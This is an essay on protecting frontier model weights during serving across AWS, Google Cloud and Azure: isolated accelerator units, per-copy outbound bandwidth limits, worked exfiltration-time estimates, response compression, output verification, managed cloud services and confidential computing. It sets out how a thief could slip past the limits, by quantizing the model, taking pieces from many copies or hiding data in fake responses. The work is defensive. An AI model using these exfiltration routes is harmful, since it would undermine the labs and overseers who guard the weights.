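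Many AI products also let the model run code on a customer's behalf. Customers can influence that code, so it should run in its own unit, away from the accelerators.

An incident at Anthropic shows the value of separating the use of a model from access to its weights. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog rud.is about the company's latest report, contractors at data-labeling firms exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform in April 2026 and obtained an API key. For about two weeks they could access Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had restricted because of its hacking ability, but they never reached its weights.

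### Placing the parts in each cloud

| Part | AWS | Google Cloud | Azure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Production account in the Workloads unit | Project in the production folder | Subscription in Online |
| Accelerators and relay | Account in the weights branch | Project in a weights folder, with a "floating" network | Subscription in a weights management group |
| Connection between them | PrivateLink | Private Service Connect | Private Link |
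| Path to the weights | Storage endpoint that allows only reads from the releases bucket | Rule in the service perimeter for model-server | Private endpoint to the releases storage account |
| Block on internet access | Service control policy against creating internet gateways | Organization policy against external addresses | Copy of the Corp policies |

On AWS, the design resembles the separate Generative AI account that AWS recommends for calling Bedrock. AWS's *Providing developers and data scientists with secure access to generative AI FMs* explains that PrivateLink gives a private network access to an endpoint in Bedrock's service account, so the calling machines need no public addresses. PrivateLink can also connect to services that customers host in their own accounts, so the lab can publish its model to its gateway and its evaluation team in the same way.

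In Azure, the lab must choose between the Corp group, for workloads on the corporate network, and the Online group, for those that may face the internet. The gateway belongs in Online. If the lab has only these two groups, the accelerators should go in Corp, because Online's default rules would probably let someone attach a public address to an accelerator machine by mistake.

The lab can leave out the connection to the hub network, but a team in Corp could still link the accelerators' network to another one later. The lab could prevent this by assigning Microsoft's optional policy on approved network links and leaving the approved list empty. A separate group for the weights, with Corp's rules and this policy, would be better than either default because people with roles on Corp as a whole would not inherit those roles there.

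Serving also lets a lab block traffic between separate copies of a model, because they don't depend on one another, whereas a training run has to connect all its accelerators. Some serving systems pass the saved state of a conversation between machines, and those machines have to stay connected. Google Cloud's fast GPU networks allow all internal traffic by default, so the lab would have to write the blocking rules itself.

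### Limits on how much data can leave

With this split, the weights can leave only through the responses. The lab can't close that route, but it can limit its bandwidth. If the weights take up W bytes and the connection carries r bits a second, copying them takes 8W/r seconds. For 2 TB at 10 gigabits a second, that is 16 × 10¹² ÷ 10¹⁰ = 1,600 seconds.

A thief can first shrink the model to 0.5 TB by rounding each weight from 16 bits to 4, usually with a modest loss of quality.

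| Outbound limit | Full 2 TB model | Model rounded to 0.5 TB |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 27 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 1 gigabit a second | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 100 megabits a second | 44 hours | 11 hours |
| 5 megabits a second | 37 days | 9 days |

Anthropic called the outbound bandwidth limits it introduced in 2025 "preliminary". Its systems can block traffic when they detect unusual bandwidth use. Anthropic expected the limits eventually to become low enough that even an attacker who had deeply compromised its systems would struggle to steal the weights before someone noticed. It also found that setting the limits forced it to learn what data was leaving its systems and why, a benefit a lab would get well before the limits were tight.

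A limit on outbound data has to be high enough to let customers' responses through. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, in *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, roughly estimate that OpenAI produces 1 TB of text a day and that a frontier model takes up about 1 TB. A single limit of 1 TB a day would therefore delay a thief by only about a day. A commenter on their post estimated 1 to 10 TB of text per data center per day and 1 to 10 TB per model, which gives a similar ratio.

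The numbers look much better if the limit applies to each copy of the model. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) studies bandwidth limits for a different purpose, to let outsiders confirm that a data center is serving models and not training them. It calculates that 72 GPUs serving a large model send about 1.4 megabytes a second, assuming 10,000 tokens a second per GPU and two bytes per token.

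Each of the lab's copies runs on two machines with 16 accelerators in total. At the same rate, a copy sends 320 kilobytes a second, or 2.6 megabits. Telemetry at 50 kilobytes a second per machine adds 0.8 megabits. The relay could limit each copy to 5 megabits a second with some slack, if the accelerators send bare tokens and the gateway adds the formatting that customers receive. At that limit, an attacker who controlled one copy would need 37 days to extract the full model, or nine for the smaller version.

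Image generation would exceed this budget. In tests by Sarbakysh and Moskvin, one image request every two seconds produced peaks of around 700 kilobytes a second, or 5.6 megabits. A lab that serves images should run those models on separate accelerators with their own limit. Loading a model also exceeded the limit in their tests, but it would not affect the lab's relay, because weights enter the accelerator unit from storage and the relay limits only outgoing data.

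The harder problem is that all 100 copies run the same software, so an attack that works on one probably works on the rest. A thief who took a different piece of the model from each copy would have all of it in about nine hours, or the smaller version in a little over two. Customers' requests would fail during that time, and somebody should notice. Using only the slack, the thief would need about 27 hours for the full model or seven for the smaller one. The lab therefore needs an alarm on total outbound traffic across regions as well as a limit on each copy, and the relay should cut traffic automatically, without waiting for a person.

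A patient thief could also stay within normal traffic. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* predicts that the servers for a lab's most powerful model will probably send out at most a few orders of magnitude more data than the model's size over its lifetime. At a ratio of 1,000 to 1, a thief who diverted 0.1% of the outgoing data over that lifetime would have a complete copy. An upload limit that leaves room for customers can't stop this, so the lab also has to check that the outgoing data consists of real responses.

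An October 2026 update to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* describes a prototype that runs on the company's live service and checks that outputs come from a specific set of weights. Such a check could expose a thief who hid pieces of the model in fake responses, because those responses would not match what the model would have written. While building the prototype, Anthropic began signing all its internal token traffic, which revealed one rare and harmless fault.

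The lab could also lower the limit by compressing responses. A small language model predicts each next token, and the code uses few bits for likely tokens and more for surprising ones. By tuning the small model to different subjects, Rinberg and colleagues shrank real chatbot conversations to about a tenth of their size. On their assumptions, that would raise the delay from one day to ten. The gateway would have to run the same small model to decompress the text, which costs money and adds latency. The researchers also tried having a small model outside the limit send yes-or-no questions to the large one. This might raise the delay to 250 days, but it recovers only some of the answers, and they don't consider it ready for use.

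### How far labs and landing zones have adopted these limits

In its newer public statements, Anthropic has confirmed that its limits are still in place but disclosed little about how strict they are. Its February 2026 risk report lists outbound bandwidth limits first among ten notable controls for weights but gives no rates. The others include cloud policies that stop anyone from writing weights to storage outside Anthropic's security perimeter, and rules that reject operations on sensitive resources from unapproved networks. The August report also has ten controls, according to rud.is, and Anthropic redacted its caveats on six without identifying which.

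In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments to measure how much isolation would slow its work, and it planned to deploy inference systems in isolated environments "in the near future". Inference seems the right place to start, because its inputs and outputs are far narrower than a research cluster's.

None of the three default landing zones appears to cap outbound volume. AWS's mandatory controls mostly protect Control Tower's own resources, Google Cloud's blueprint blocks outbound connections until someone allows them, and Azure's Corp rules forbid public endpoints. Such rules control which connections are allowed, but an allowed connection can carry as much data as the hardware permits. In its AI guidance, AWS suggests alarms for unusual traffic volumes, which are closer to a cap, but its rate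 limits apply to incoming requests. The lab has to build the relay itself with ordinary traffic-shaping software and give control of it to people who don't run the serving machines.

### When the provider runs the model

Many customers prefer to buy AI through the cloud they already use. Anthropic's February report lists Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex and Azure alongside its own direct service. On some of these services, the weights run in accounts that Anthropic doesn't control.

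Amazon Bedrock is the clearest example. AWS's *Data protection* describes one "Model Deployment Account" for each model provider in each region where Bedrock is available. The Bedrock team owns and operates these accounts. After a lab delivers a model, Bedrock copies the lab's inference and training software into them. The lab cannot access the accounts, Bedrock's logs, customers' prompts or the model's replies.

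This reassures customers who worry that a model developer might read their data. However, it also means that the lab's own policies, storage rule and outbound limit don't apply in AWS's accounts, and that the lab can't look up who has read the weights there. Disabling the lab's encryption key would probably not recall a copy that AWS had already made. AWS says that Mantle, the engine that runs Bedrock's models, eliminates any technical means for AWS operators to access customer data, and AWS's *Endpoints supported by Amazon Bedrock* confirms that all Bedrock models use it. Because customer data is not the same thing as a supplier's weights, a lab should ask AWS to make the same commitment about weights in writing.

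Anthropic also sells through the clouds in ways that leave it in charge of the serving software:

| Service | Who operates it | Where the weights run |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | AWS | Accounts run by the Bedrock team |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | Possibly outside AWS for workspaces created before 18 September 2026 |
| Microsoft Foundry, hosted on Azure | Anthropic | Azure infrastructure |
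| Microsoft Foundry, hosted on Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic's infrastructure |

The details for AWS come from Anthropic's documentation, and those for Azure from Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*. In Foundry, customers can choose either kind of hosting for recent Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models, but the more capable Fable and Mythos models run only on Anthropic's infrastructure. Security might be one reason, but it can't be the only one, because several older models, such as Opus 4.7, also run only there.

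People disagree about how much extra risk a managed service adds. The essay *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that a promise to withstand corporate espionage has to cover espionage teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon, the companies that host Anthropic's models. On that view, a lab is exposed as soon as it rents a machine. I think a managed service still adds real risk, because the provider's staff and software then handle the weights as part of their normal work, and the lab has no list of who those staff are. Selling across several clouds adds to the exposure. According to rud.is's summary of Anthropic's August report, the company expected its attack surface to grow as new computing capacity came online at providers with uneven security.

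The hypothetical lab could reasonably sell its older and smaller models wherever customers want them and serve the newest only from units that it operates, though it would lose some sales. When it hands over a model, it should treat the provider's account as another one that can read the weights, and agree with the provider in advance on regions, access records and a deletion date.

### Confidential computing for serving

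Confidential computing could give the lab back some control over machines that other people run. As in Azure's sovereign landing zone, a new serving machine would have to prove which software it was running before the lab's key service released the key to the weights. The key service would check the software's fingerprint against the lab's list of approved versions.

Larbi and Peterside explain that Google Cloud gives each virtual machine its own hardware-based keys, which even Google can't extract, and encrypts data passing between processors and GPUs. They recommend this setup for sensitive customer data, but it would also protect weights. It would also make it hard to replace the serving software with a version that leaks them, since the key service would not release keys to the altered version.

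This suits serving better than training, where the code changes every day. Serving software might change once a week, so a second person can review each version and add its fingerprint to the approved list.

Model size has been the main obstacle to confidential GPU inference. The first confidential GPU machines on Azure and Google Cloud had one NVIDIA H100 accelerator each, while the lab's 2 TB model needs at least 11 larger ones. NVIDIA designed its next generation, Blackwell, to protect traffic between accelerators as well. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available* quotes NVIDIA as saying that Claude runs there on GB300 GPUs, which are Blackwell GPUs, but that doesn't show whether confidential mode is on. Each copy of the lab's model also spans two machines, so the lab should ask whether the protection covers the link between them before relying on it.

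Confidential computing doesn't protect against an attacker who takes over the approved serving software, but the relay's limit would still apply because it doesn't depend on that software working correctly.
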